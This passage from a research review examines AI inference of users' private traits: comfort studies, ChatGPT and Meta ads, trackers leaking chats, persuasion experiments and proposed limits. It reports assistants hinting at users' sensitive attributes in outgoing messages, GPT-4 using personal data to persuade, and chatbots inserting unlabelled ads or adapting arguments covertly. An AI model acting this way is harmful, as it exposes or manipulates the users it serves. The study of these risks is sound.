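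Radway and colleagues also asked people, before and after using the app, how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to their data. Comfort fell for all four types of data, most for photos and least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. In a final optional question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they wouldn't, about a quarter of whom said they were already careful. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing data than before. These are stated intentions, and some participants may have said what they thought privacy researchers wanted to hear.

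Comfort fell most among people who thought the inferences were accurate and were also uncomfortable with them. People tended to be more at ease with a correct inference than with a wrong one, but seeing what the app could do made them less willing to share the data it used. Someone can reasonably react in both ways. For instance, she may not mind an app knowing her occupation but realise from its correct guess what else it could work out.

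### Reactions to inferences from people's own chats

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own conversations. These users had given their data to an AI for help, which most of Priva-See's participants had not. Half were men and half women, all were between 18 and 54, and 15 used a language model every day. The researchers recruited them through a university's volunteer pool, social media and personal referrals, so the group isn't representative of ChatGPT's users. The participants also rated their own familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

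Each participant exported their ChatGPT history and loaded it into the researchers' tool during a 90-minute video call. They spent about 15 minutes looking through the tool's inferences, which it had sorted into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, patterns of behaviour, relationships and goals. They could trace any inference back to the messages it came from. From each category, they chose one inference that stood out, and the tool added the one it had scored as most sensitive among the rest. This gave 215 inferences in total, 12 per person except for one participant, whose history produced only one inference about relationships.

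Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 for accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness, comfort, surprise and how well it captured something meaningful about them. They then completed a mood questionnaire and an interview. The researchers saw an inference only if the participant chose to share it, which probably made it easier for participants to be honest about embarrassing ones.

Most reactions were mild. Average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, and on the mood questionnaire participants averaged 4.33 for "interested" but only 1.67 for "upset" and 1.72 for "afraid". One compared the tool to a journal because it showed them patterns they hadn't noticed in their own chats. But 14 of the 18 participants gave a comfort rating of 1 or 2 to at least one inference. For example, one woman saw an inference about her perseverance while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. She found it hard to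 be reminded of that time and was taken aback by how much she had told OpenAI.

Comfort depended strongly on whether an inference was both intrusive and surprising, a combination that Monteiro and colleagues call the "creepy corner".

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Mean comfort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
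| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The remaining 98 inferences fell elsewhere on the two scales. People were uncomfortable with inferences they called intrusive, but "uncomfortable" and "intrusive" mean nearly the same thing, so the effect of surprise is more interesting. Intrusive inferences that people had expected scored 1.43 points higher on comfort than those they hadn't. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, surprise lowered comfort separately from intrusiveness. The size of the 1.43-point gap is uncertain, though, because one of the two averages behind it, 3.17, comes from only 12 ratings.

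Surprise seems to change what people object to. Participants objected to what the system had inferred when an inference was merely intrusive, but when it was also unexpected, they wanted to know how the system could have worked it out. Of the 18, 15 raised this second concern. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't realised that her messages could lead to that inference, though she didn't dispute it or regret anything she had typed. There might have been other possible inferences she hadn't anticipated either.

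Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate. Of these, they judged 23 (13.9%) not worth the system knowing. Their reasons were:

- **The wrong setting.** Twelve participants described inferences that didn't belong with what they used ChatGPT for. One used it mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.
- **No purpose.** Nine couldn't see how the knowledge would help. One agreed with an inference about how she planned things but had no idea why the system would want it.
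- **Sensitivity.** Five thought the subject itself was out of bounds.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would predict the preference for keeping work and family separate. Twelve of the 18 participants mentioned the setting and five mentioned the sensitivity of the subject, but with so few people the difference is only suggestive.

An unwelcome inference is a more serious problem than a useless one. Fifteen accurate inferences made participants uncomfortable, including one about legal records that pointed to a participant's gender identity and one that revealed a researcher's unpublished ideas. Another 22 inferences were uncomfortable and inaccurate. Some of these came from text that wasn't about the participant, such as a job advertisement pasted into a chat. In another case, the system mistook a single request for a habit.

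Those counts make accurate inferences look riskier than they were, because there were far more of them. Participants rated only about 34 inferences as inaccurate, and roughly 65% of those made them uncomfortable, compared with 9% of the accurate ones. As with Priva-See, an inference was much more likely to bother people if it was wrong. But eliminating every error would still leave the 15 accurate inferences that made participants uncomfortable, about two fifths of the uncomfortable cases counted here.

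### What could reconcile the findings

Accuracy means different things in these studies. Ellix is a machine with an alarming ability, whereas participants in the phone and chat studies judged individual statements about themselves. People might prefer a given statement to be right and still wish that no machine could produce it. Priva-See's results fit this well, because its participants were more comfortable with accurate inferences but became less willing to share their data.

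Imagining a system may also be more unsettling than using one. In *The robotic mentalist*, Finkel and Krämer (2022) had people in a laboratory talk to a robot that recommended gift vouchers. They varied how well the robot seemed to understand other minds and whether the company behind it seemed manipulative. They had predicted that people would trust a perceptive robot less if the company seemed manipulative, but found no significant difference in how credible people thought the robot was. Credibility is not the same as intrusiveness, and a voucher recommendation reveals little about a person. Still, the result suggests that people may barely notice an ability in a real conversation even if it sounds sinister when described.

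That can't be the whole explanation, because people in the study by Reitinger and colleagues used a real system with their own data, and most of them found something creepy. One difference is that advertising profiles offered them little in return. In the chat study, usefulness and comfort had a correlation of 0.613, and one participant was willing to put aside "being a little creeped out" if the system saved time. *Head and Heart* (Grundke, 2023) reports experiments in which 104 people worked with a real robot and 589 with a simulated AI, both of which outperformed them at work tasks. The best predictor of people's willingness to interact with the machine again was how useful it seemed. The comparison is loose because these machines didn't infer people's thoughts.

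Usefulness could also explain why accuracy appears to make people comfortable. In the chat study, accurate inferences tended to be useful (a correlation of 0.646), since an assistant can do little with a wrong inference about its user. People may therefore have been comfortable with accurate inferences more because they expected better help than because the inferences were accurate.

The results might also differ because accuracy makes people more comfortable with ordinary inferences but less comfortable with sensitive ones. The following table illustrates this with invented figures, assuming that 80% of inferences are ordinary and that the system is equally accurate on both kinds.

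| Type of inference | Comfortable if accurate | Comfortable if inaccurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (80%) | 90% | 50% |
| Sensitive (20%) | 20% | 40% |
| All together | 76% | 48% |

People in this example are much more comfortable with accurate inferences overall, but less comfortable with them when the inferences are sensitive. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would miss this difference and conclude that accuracy is harmless. Priva-See's overall correlation could hide a similar pattern, and the explanations people gave suggest that it might.

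Reitinger and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this account, because people with more sensitive interests in their data were no more likely to find the displays creepy. But sensitivity in that study was based on a general list from earlier research, while Priva-See's participants explained what was sensitive to them. Reitinger and colleagues point out that a person may feel as protective of an interest in massage therapy as of one in gambling. An inferred pregnancy may be joyful news to one person and a secret to another, so a general list will predict individual reactions badly.

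How specific an inference is also affects whether people find it intrusive. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), people became less concerned about data collection once they saw the interests Google had assigned to them, because these seemed generic compared with how they described themselves. According to the paper, this relief may be misplaced, since many generic labels together can describe a person in detail. People may also be comfortable with an accurate inference only because it's true of nearly everyone. For example, someone who doesn't mind a system inferring that they live in a suburb may object if it correctly infers their street address.

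Participants may also have been unusually relaxed about their data. The studies required them to hand over their chat history, give an app access to their photos and calendar, or let a browser extension track their browsing. About half of the eligible people whom Radway and colleagues recruited did not accept or consent. Of the roughly 780 people who started the study by Reitinger and colleagues, 458 dropped out or ran out of time during the first survey, and only 223 completed both surveys. Many probably left because installing software was a chore, and participants in the phone study scored about as high on a standard privacy questionnaire as people in earlier research. But anyone who can't bear accurate inferences had good reason to leave. Their absence would raise average comfort and could also make accuracy look more welcome than it is in the wider population.

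### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In the phone, browsing and chat studies, people rated whatever inferences the system made, so accurate inferences may also have differed from inaccurate ones in topic, usefulness and specificity. A better test would randomly vary whether the inferences people see are accurate.

Researchers could start by asking people for facts about themselves, and for how private each fact is to them, in a survey some weeks before the main study. An AI would then infer the same facts from each person's chats. When it got one right, a coin toss would decide whether the person saw the correct inference or an altered one that was equally specific and on an equally private topic, such as migraine instead of asthma. The simplest analysis would be:

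> discomfort = a + b × accurate + c × sensitive + d × accurate × sensitive

Here "accurate" and "sensitive" are each 1 or 0. The effect of accuracy is b when the topic is ordinary and b + d when it is sensitive. If people object to accuracy itself, both effects should be positive. If they object only to exposure, b should be zero or negative and b + d should be positive. In the invented table above, b is −40 percentage points and b + d is +20. If b + d were also zero or negative, people would be at least as comfortable when a system got their secrets right as when it got them wrong. Their objection would then have to be to the topic or to the guessing.

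The researchers could test the other explanations in the same way. To test surprise, they could tell half the participants in advance what the system can infer. To test usefulness, they could attach a helpful suggestion to half of the inferences and show the rest alone. Another group could read about the system without using it, which would show how much of the unease comes from imagination. Varying how much each person is offered to take part would help with the problem of consent. If those who joined only for a high payment were less comfortable with the inferences, the volunteers in ordinary studies would be a poor guide to everyone else.

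This would take far more than 18 people. A study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d (here Cohen's d). For an effect as large as the one Grundke and colleagues found, that is about 130 per group. Detecting an equally large difference between the effects on ordinary and sensitive topics takes about four times as many people in total, or just over 1,000. The number could be lower if each person rated several inferences.

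It would also help to measure what people do. A participant who rates an inference as uncomfortable but still has the feature switched on a month later may have decided the feature is worth the discomfort, or forgotten about it. If a participant politely rates an inference 4 out of 5 and then deletes her chat history, the deletion is clearer evidence of her reaction.

Attributes such as asthma suit this design because the researchers can collect the facts beforehand. Mental states are harder to verify. To learn whether a system had correctly inferred that someone was anxious on Tuesday afternoon or planning to leave her job, the researchers would have to ask her at the time, perhaps by messaging her phone several times a day. Those questions could feel intrusive too, and she would learn from them what the system was trying to infer, which would remove some of the surprise the experiment was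 meant to measure.

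## What others can do with an inference

How people feel about an inference depends heavily on who receives it. In the browsing study by Reitinger and colleagues, more people found it creepy for a data broker to sell guesses about them than for Google to make those guesses. A guess about Alice's health could reach an advertiser, a hotel clerk or her employer, any of whom could use it for a purpose she didn't have in mind when she asked for help with an email. Privacy lawyers call this secondary use. Some kinds are already routine, and others are only predicted so far.

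### Advertisers

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. The company says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects to show ads. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but MacRumors (2025) points out that the only way to keep Meta from using their AI conversations this way is not to use the AI. The change did not apply in the EU or the UK at launch.

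OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Adults on the free plan and on a cheap paid plan called Go see them below the answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system considers "the context and intent of your current conversation" when it selects an ad, and may rank competing ads partly by what the advertisers bid. Advertisers can also supply "context hints", which OpenAI's guide for advertisers defines as descriptions of the conversations where their product might be relevant. If a user has personalised ads switched on, past chats and memories can also influence the choice. Users who switch them off still get ads based on the current chat. To avoid ads altogether, a user has to pay for a more expensive plan or accept fewer messages on the free one.

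OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rule out ads in conversations that involve a serious illness, grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship, or that show an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Protecting people at vulnerable moments in this way requires OpenAI's software to make more inferences about their mental states, such as whether they are lonely or dependent on ChatGPT. That seems a fair trade as long as OpenAI uses those inferences only to withhold ads.

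The wording of both companies' rules leaves gaps. Meta's rule covers conversations about health, but someone who asks about hotel fridges and the sugar in a breakfast buffet may reveal diabetes without having such a conversation. OpenAI's rule mainly restricts where ads appear. By itself, it wouldn't stop a chat about debts from influencing the ad beside a later chat about holidays. (These are gaps in the wording, and not evidence that either company exploits them.)

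OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see chats, memories or names. But an advertiser can still learn something from a click. If a removals firm writes a context hint about people planning to move abroad, and sends everyone who clicks the ad to a separate web page, it can guess that visitors to that page are thinking of emigrating. The guess is uncertain because OpenAI treats hints as guidance, not strict conditions.

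Other companies are building services on top of these ads. Rijo (2026) reports in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that the advertising firm StackAdapt offers to show further ads, on television and on websites, to people who have seen an ad in ChatGPT. If advertisers get only totals, it's puzzling how the firm matches a view to a person, and it hasn't explained this. The Keyword reports that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, though OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations.

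Much of this advertising needs little insight into anyone's mind. Google also places ads in its AI answers. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that, in data on five shopping categories, the ads were concentrated in clothing and electronics.

### Conversations that reach trackers

Advertising companies can also receive parts of conversations through the tracking scripts on chatbot websites. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026, using their own accounts and prepared prompts. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent the user's exact words.

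The titles leak through tracking scripts, an older web technology that routinely collects page titles. Most chatbots generate a short title for each conversation, which often becomes the title of the web page. On a news site, the page title reveals which article someone is reading, but on a chatbot it can reveal what someone wants help with.

Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose chatbots leaked conversation titles or prompts. For eight of those, a single company received both the conversation data and the user's email address, and in six cases Bekos and colleagues could see how the company would link the two. Among the specialised services, some health chatbots passed on a test prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation title and the email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

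In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots, and 17 of them shared some information with a third party. Three sent readable text from both the question and the answer to a Microsoft service that records what happens on a page. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports on a Spanish study of nine leading assistants. All nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active.

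A chat title is usually a summary of what the user typed, but a tracker that receives a title about anxiety along with an email address can draw an inference from them. These studies document what the websites sent, not what the recipients did with it, and some of the leaks were probably unintended. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question before Bekos and colleagues ran their follow-up tests.

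### A market in intentions

In late 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argued that companies will start to trade in people's intentions before people have made up their minds. They call this the intention economy. Advertisers now buy people's attention, either immediately or for a set time, such as next month on a billboard. Chaudhary and Penn expect them to bid instead on what a person might do. In their example, quoted by Conversable Economist (2025), a chatbot recalls that its user has felt overworked and offers to book the cinema ticket they had talked about. The cinema has paid for the suggestion, and the chatbot has phrased it to suit the user's vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery.

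Chaudhary and Penn conceded that this was "more aspiration than reality" when they wrote. Their evidence was mostly statements and products from technology companies, which the University of Cambridge lists in its summary. For example, OpenAI had asked for data that "expresses human intention", and Apple had released a tool called App Intents that helps Siri predict what someone will do next. Some of this evidence is weak, because OpenAI was looking for training data and an "intent" in software is often just a request to perform an action, such as setting an alarm.

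The economics blog Conversable Economist expressed some doubt that any of this is new, noting that Vance Packard had warned in 1957 about advertisers manipulating people's desires. Search engines are a closer precedent. Someone who searches for "cheap flights to Rome" reveals an intention, and advertisers have been bidding on such searches for over two decades.

Part of the prediction has since come true with ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI now infers the intent of a conversation, and advertisers bid to appear beside it. However, OpenAI says it doesn't sell user data and that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, OpenAI sells access to people with a certain intention but keeps the inference. This is closer to search advertising than to the cinema example, in which the chatbot makes the sale.

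*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a test of a chatbot that worked personalised, unlabelled ads into its replies. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions.

An intention market would also make it hard to tell prediction from persuasion. Suppose a system predicts that a man will go to the cinema and suggests a film to him, and he goes. The system would count this as a correct prediction, although he might have stayed at home without the suggestion.

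### Does knowing a person make an AI more persuasive?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data helps an AI to persuade. The study's 900 participants first stated their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each then spent about ten minutes debating either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, arguing for a randomly assigned side. Half of the opponents could see the participant's survey answers, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

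Participants who faced GPT-4 with their personal data had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than participants who faced a person without it. For GPT-4 without the data, the odds were 22% higher, which could be chance. The larger figure therefore combines two effects:

> 1.81 = 1.22 × 1.49

The first factor is the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person, and the second is the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Only the second matters for privacy. The original article reported it as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) gives the correct P value as 0.07, with a plausible range for the effect from a 3% decrease in the odds to a 128% increase. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with the data can be more persuasive than people, but it no longer shows that the data was the reason. People who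 received the same data about their opponents did no better than people who didn't.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a far larger study in 2025, with more than 91,000 conversations about political issues. They personalised the AI's arguments to people's demographic data or initial opinions, using instructions, extra training on examples, and a reward model (a second model that scores possible replies). According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), personalisation had a small effect compared with the size of the model, its training, and instructions to use particular rhetorical strategies.

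The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, mainly because the 81% comes from a comparison with human opponents, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised AI with other AI. Salvi and colleagues also had only 150 debates with the informed GPT-4 and 150 with the uninformed one, too few to detect a small effect. The range they now report easily includes one, which would mean no effect. The tasks differed as well. Defending an assigned position for ten minutes is an unusual way to discuss politics, and people may give up a position they never believed in, such as support for school uniforms, more readily than a real conviction.

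The kind of personal information might also matter. In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to people's demographics were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Adding more attributes didn't help. In their later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and that better systems might succeed. The critics' own research supports that possibility. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) matched messages to people's psychological profiles instead, and found them more influential than generic messages across studies with 1,788 participants in total.

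*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings on tailored persuasion conflicting, and cites the view that tailoring should draw on personality or moral values, not demographics. If that is right, inferences about what someone is like or cares about would be more useful to a persuader than their age and education. Researchers have only begun to test this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) looks at a more troubling case, in which a model adapts its arguments to signals from a person's body without telling them.

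Mistaken personalisation can backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals in two studies. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one study, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Persuaders therefore have good reason to want accurate inferences. People in the phone and chat studies were also more comfortable with accurate inferences, but the errors they disliked might have helped protect them from anyone trying to influence them.

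### What an assistant's messages give away

An assistant that books a hotel or answers a colleague also passes information to whoever reads the message. In the InferPriv test, Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a second model read an assistant's replies and guess private facts about the user. The test combined ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine messages. In each case, three records in the assistant's memory, such as a tax deduction for insulin and a glucose monitor, pointed to the attribute.

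Huang and colleagues wanted to exclude cases where the assistant had to act on the sensitive fact, as it might when choosing a kosher meal for a company dinner. They used three language models to judge which requirements each task involved, then checked the cases on which the models disagreed.

The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the attribute outright and how often the reader's first guess was right, after subtracting lucky guesses. It gives both rates with and without an instruction not to overshare sensitive information.

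| Model | Named, no instruction | Guessed, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Guessed, with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction stopped most models from naming the attribute but was much less effective against hints. Neither asking GPT-6.1-Sol to reason for longer nor deleting the name of the condition from its memory solved the problem. The deletion left the rate at 20.6% under the privacy instruction, because the assistant can infer diabetes from a list of diabetic supplies and act on it. The assistants met the stated requirements about as often with the privacy instruction as without it, so the leaks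 weren't necessary for doing the job well.

Unlike most hotel clerks, the reader in this test was trying to uncover secrets. A clerk asked for a fridge "for medication" will probably find one and think no more about it. The results are more worrying if the recipient is a company whose software reads every message, or a colleague who is already suspicious. Huang and colleagues count any correct guess as a privacy violation, although some users would happily mention a pregnancy to get an aisle seat. They suggest that the assistant ask the user before sending a reply that could reveal something sensitive, or leave out the reason when asking whether the room has a fridge.

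Hints can also mislead. Requests for non-alcoholic drinks were among the clues that someone was pregnant, and requests for food cooked without alcohol were among the clues that someone was Muslim. A colleague who reads that someone would rather not drink at the company dinner might conclude that the person is pregnant or Muslim, when the reason may be that they are driving home.

### Employers, courts and partners

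Anyone who obtains a person's chats can draw inferences from them, even if the chatbot never did. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve its consumers' conversations, including deleted ones, because of a lawsuit by The New York Times. Mireshghallah and Li point out that the order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. They also report that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok and that more than 225,000 OpenAI logins appeared on criminal marketplaces. These incidents show that outsiders can get hold of chats, but they don't show whether anyone has used inferences from those chats to harm the people who wrote them.

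An abusive partner with a few minutes on someone's unlocked phone may not need a leak. He could read ChatGPT's summary of her or ask it what has been worrying her lately, which would be much faster than reading through months of messages. AI can also help him search for information about her online. Mireshghallah and Li had ChatGPT's research tool look for the name of a person's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions, and it found the name in an online comment.

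Employers have used software to judge people's character from their behaviour. The American recruitment company HireVue scored job candidates partly on their facial expressions in recorded interviews, and announced in 2021 that it had stopped. Facial expressions are weak evidence of feelings, so this use is hard to defend, and some laws now restrict it.

A wrong inference usually does more harm in employment than in advertising, where the worst result may be an irrelevant ad. In an invented example, an employer with 1,000 staff buys software that detects plans to resign. Fifty people plan to leave, and the software flags 40 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 950, or 95 people, so about 70% of the people it flags have no plans to leave. If their manager passes them over for promotion without saying why, they can't correct the mistake because they don't know about it. Some may resign in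 frustration, which would make the software look accurate.

An insurer could make a similar mistake with Alice. Her remark that she had a fever "again" led a model to infer that she might have an ongoing health problem, but she may just have caught two colds. A chatbot that acts on this inference might suggest seeing a doctor, which would do her little harm, but an insurer could charge her more for years.

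### Saying less

People may also start to censor themselves, which can harm them even if nobody ever reads what they write. *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) describes a study in which Saha and his colleagues monitored people's social media with their knowledge. Some participants posted less often, expressed fewer emotions, or chose more "appropriate" language. Surveillance may also affect what people read. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance. His traffic data can't show what individual readers were thinking, but the timing is consistent with self-censorship.

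Saha predicts, but has not shown, that people will censor what they tell chatbots once they believe someone is recording or studying their words. He thinks people confide in chatbots because they seem private and free of judgment. It's hard to tell from social media how strong this effect would be. People posting online have friends and colleagues to impress, while chatbot users may not mind if only software reads their messages. But chatbot users probably also share things they would never post, so they have more to hold back.

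Inference could make people give up more when they censor themselves. If others could learn only what she wrote, a woman could leave out her diagnosis and still ask for advice. But Wang and Feamster found that people are little better than chance at telling what a model could infer from a text, so she can't be sure which details to omit. To be safe, she would have to avoid the whole subject, and might then never ask whether a symptom is serious or whether her partner's behaviour is normal.

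An experiment could test whether people ask a chatbot fewer sensitive questions when they know it draws and stores inferences about them. Researchers would tell a random half of its new users about the inferences, then compare what the two groups ask over the following months. They would need the comparison because questions that people decide not to ask leave no record. If the informed group asked fewer questions about health, debt or relationships, the difference would be an estimate of how many questions its members had held back.

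## Which limits users accept

People would have less reason to hold back if they trusted a system to keep its inferences within limits they had agreed to. Researchers have rarely asked users directly what those limits should be. In an early attempt, *A Study of Comfortability between Interactive AI and Human*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked how comfortable people are with an AI that predicts their intentions. They concluded that people accept it if their data stays private and under their control. Their experiment didn't test this conclusion, though later studies support parts of it.

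### A guessing game with an AI

Thirteen people at the University of Washington took part. Each sat at a table with five pairs of objects, such as a book and a marker, and mimed using one tool in front of a laptop, for instance by pretending to write on their palm. Over a video call, either an AI or a hidden person guessed the tool, and the guess appeared on the laptop. Each participant did this four times with different tools. Afterwards, on scales from 0 to 5, they rated their comfort during the experiment at 4.2 on average and their concern about AI that can predict their thoughts at 2.6.

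The participants were unusually familiar with AI. Eight of the 13 (61.5%) had a background in robotics, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the mild reactions. The AI was also right less often in the game than the hidden humans were (64% of the time, compared with 88.9%), so no participant encountered an AI that could read intentions better than a person can.

The task was also a kind of charades, in which someone who mimes a marker wants the watcher to guess "marker". Alice didn't write her email so that a chatbot would work out how she felt about her job. If people are comfortable with guesses they want a system to make, that is weak evidence that they would be comfortable with inferences they didn't invite.

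The conclusion about privacy and control rests on what participants said, mostly before the game began. When asked what would make AI systems more comfortable to use, most mentioned privacy, trust or reliability, and one complained of feeling "being watched all the time". But everyone in the experiment agreed to the same filming and had the same control over it, so the experiment did not test whether privacy or control changes what users accept. To test this, researchers could tell a random half of participants that the video would be deleted at once and the other half that a company would keep it, and give some people in each group a button to stop the AI from guessing.

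Wang, Duan and colleagues also report that participants could usually tell the AI from the human, and that this ability was unrelated to their comfort. Participants were right in about 32 of 52 cases (61.5%). Guessing would give a result at least that far from 50% about one time in eight, so they may not have been able to tell the difference. With only 13 people, a correlation with comfort would have had to exceed roughly 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance.

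### Should an AI guess only as well as a person?

The same paper advises developers to match an AI's speed and accuracy to a human's so that the interaction feels natural. Participants had taken slow or wrong answers as signs of a machine. The AI in the study was slower and less accurate than the humans, so following this advice meant improving it. Developers would have to add delays and mistakes to apply the same advice to a language model that can profile a stranger much faster than a human investigator can.

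Deliberate mistakes would probably make people less comfortable, since the phone users Radway and colleagues studied preferred accurate inferences. It's also unclear which human's accuracy should be the standard, since Alice's sister would guess her state of mind much better than a hotel clerk would. And capping the accuracy of the guesses a user sees wouldn't stop the provider from keeping better ones in its user model.

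Limiting the subjects a system draws conclusions about seems more sensible. Wang and colleagues, who ran the design sessions with 26 AI practitioners, suggest that researchers explore "intentionally limited inference", along with ambiguity and systems that sometimes turn themselves off. A writing aid that infers nothing about health protects Alice better than one that infers her illnesses as accurately as a human colleague would.

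### Who may use an inference

The most detailed evidence on limits comes from a study by Monteiro and colleagues, in which 18 ChatGPT users reviewed 215 inferences made from their own chats. They rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for all inferences and for the two categories that differed most.

| Recipient and use | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
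| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI provider, to improve later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants were slightly more comfortable with the provider using inferences about their relationships than with advertisers using inferences about their interests. Who receives an inference therefore seems to matter at least as much as what it is about, as the theory of contextual integrity would predict. Even the nine participants with the strongest general concern about privacy gave the provider an average rating of 3.56.

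The 3.75 may partly reflect resignation. One participant said that help with emails was worth the intrusion on her boundaries, and that she had "consented and signed away that violation". Others felt they had chosen to deal with the provider but not with advertisers, who they feared would exploit weak points such as a health condition or trouble managing time. Several wanted to check what a tool was going to do before it acted.

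The low score for tools is less informative than it looks because about half the participants found the idea too abstract to separate from advertising. One asked during the survey what "third-party tools" meant. In 137 of the 215 cases, people gave tools and advertisers the same rating. They might become more comfortable after using such tools, or less comfortable after a tool makes a mistake on their behalf.

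Each question also paired one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't show which of the two people objected to. No question covered a case like ChatGPT's ads, which OpenAI itself chooses using the conversation. These ads combine the recipient people liked best with a purpose many disliked. At least one participant cared more about the purpose, and found a visible recommendation less intrusive than a chatbot that quietly changed how it talked to them.

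Monteiro and colleagues then estimated how each of a participant's other ratings predicted comfort, holding the rest constant. Accuracy had no reliable effect for any of the three uses. Each extra point of usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher comfort rating by about 2.4 for the provider and 1.5 for tools, but made no difference for advertisers. Surprise reduced comfort with advertisers and tools, but had no reliable effect on comfort with the provider. So a provider may be able to earn permission by being helpful, but knowing something useful about a person doesn't help an advertiser do so. These estimates are rough because the study had only 18 participants, but they fit the earlier evidence that accuracy isn't people's main objection.

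Forbidding advertisers to use a fixed list of topics would not fully solve the problem because, according to *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising*, no topic is sensitive for everyone. On average, people were more comfortable with ads based on what they were viewing than with ads based on a stored profile, but for the most sensitive topics this approach didn't make them more comfortable. The article suggests that people facing problems with their health, money, relationships or behaviour may need stricter protection than others. A company could protect them without identifying them by applying the stricter rules to everyone.

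### Limits at three points

At the end of each session, participants sketched on a digital whiteboard how they would want a system to handle inferences about them. Monteiro and colleagues sorted these wishes by whether the limit would apply when the system draws an inference (generation), keeps it (retention), or passes it to someone else (transmission).

Participants objected to the system generating profiles from material they had supplied only for a task. One had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business students, and the system inferred that they were interested in acting. Others had pasted in someone else's text or shared an account with another person. Participants accepted that they had entered the material themselves, but didn't think this entitled the system to turn it into lasting claims about them. The researchers propose showing people each new inference beside the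 messages that led to it and letting them accept or reject it before the system uses it again.

Three kinds of control would apply to inferences the system keeps:

- **Correction** deals with false inferences. One participant wanted to reply to the system that it was wrong because she had "only asked you one time".
- **Restriction** keeps a true inference available for the user's own conversations but stops anyone else from using it.
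- **Expiry** removes an inference when its moment has passed. One participant wanted some information to last only for a single chat.

Participants wanted the system to ask them before transmitting information. The researchers recommend separate approval for each recipient and each purpose, because someone may want a tool to use a fact for one job but not another.

Alice's sick-leave email led to two inferences, that she feels pressure to work while ill and that she may have an ongoing health problem. This is one way to apply the limits to them:

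| Point | Pressure to work while ill | Possible ongoing health problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | The chatbot may use it to improve this email but not add it to her profile | The chatbot shows her that the guess rests on the word "again" and asks before storing it |
| Retention | It expires when the chat ends | She corrects it if she only had two colds, or restricts it if it's true |
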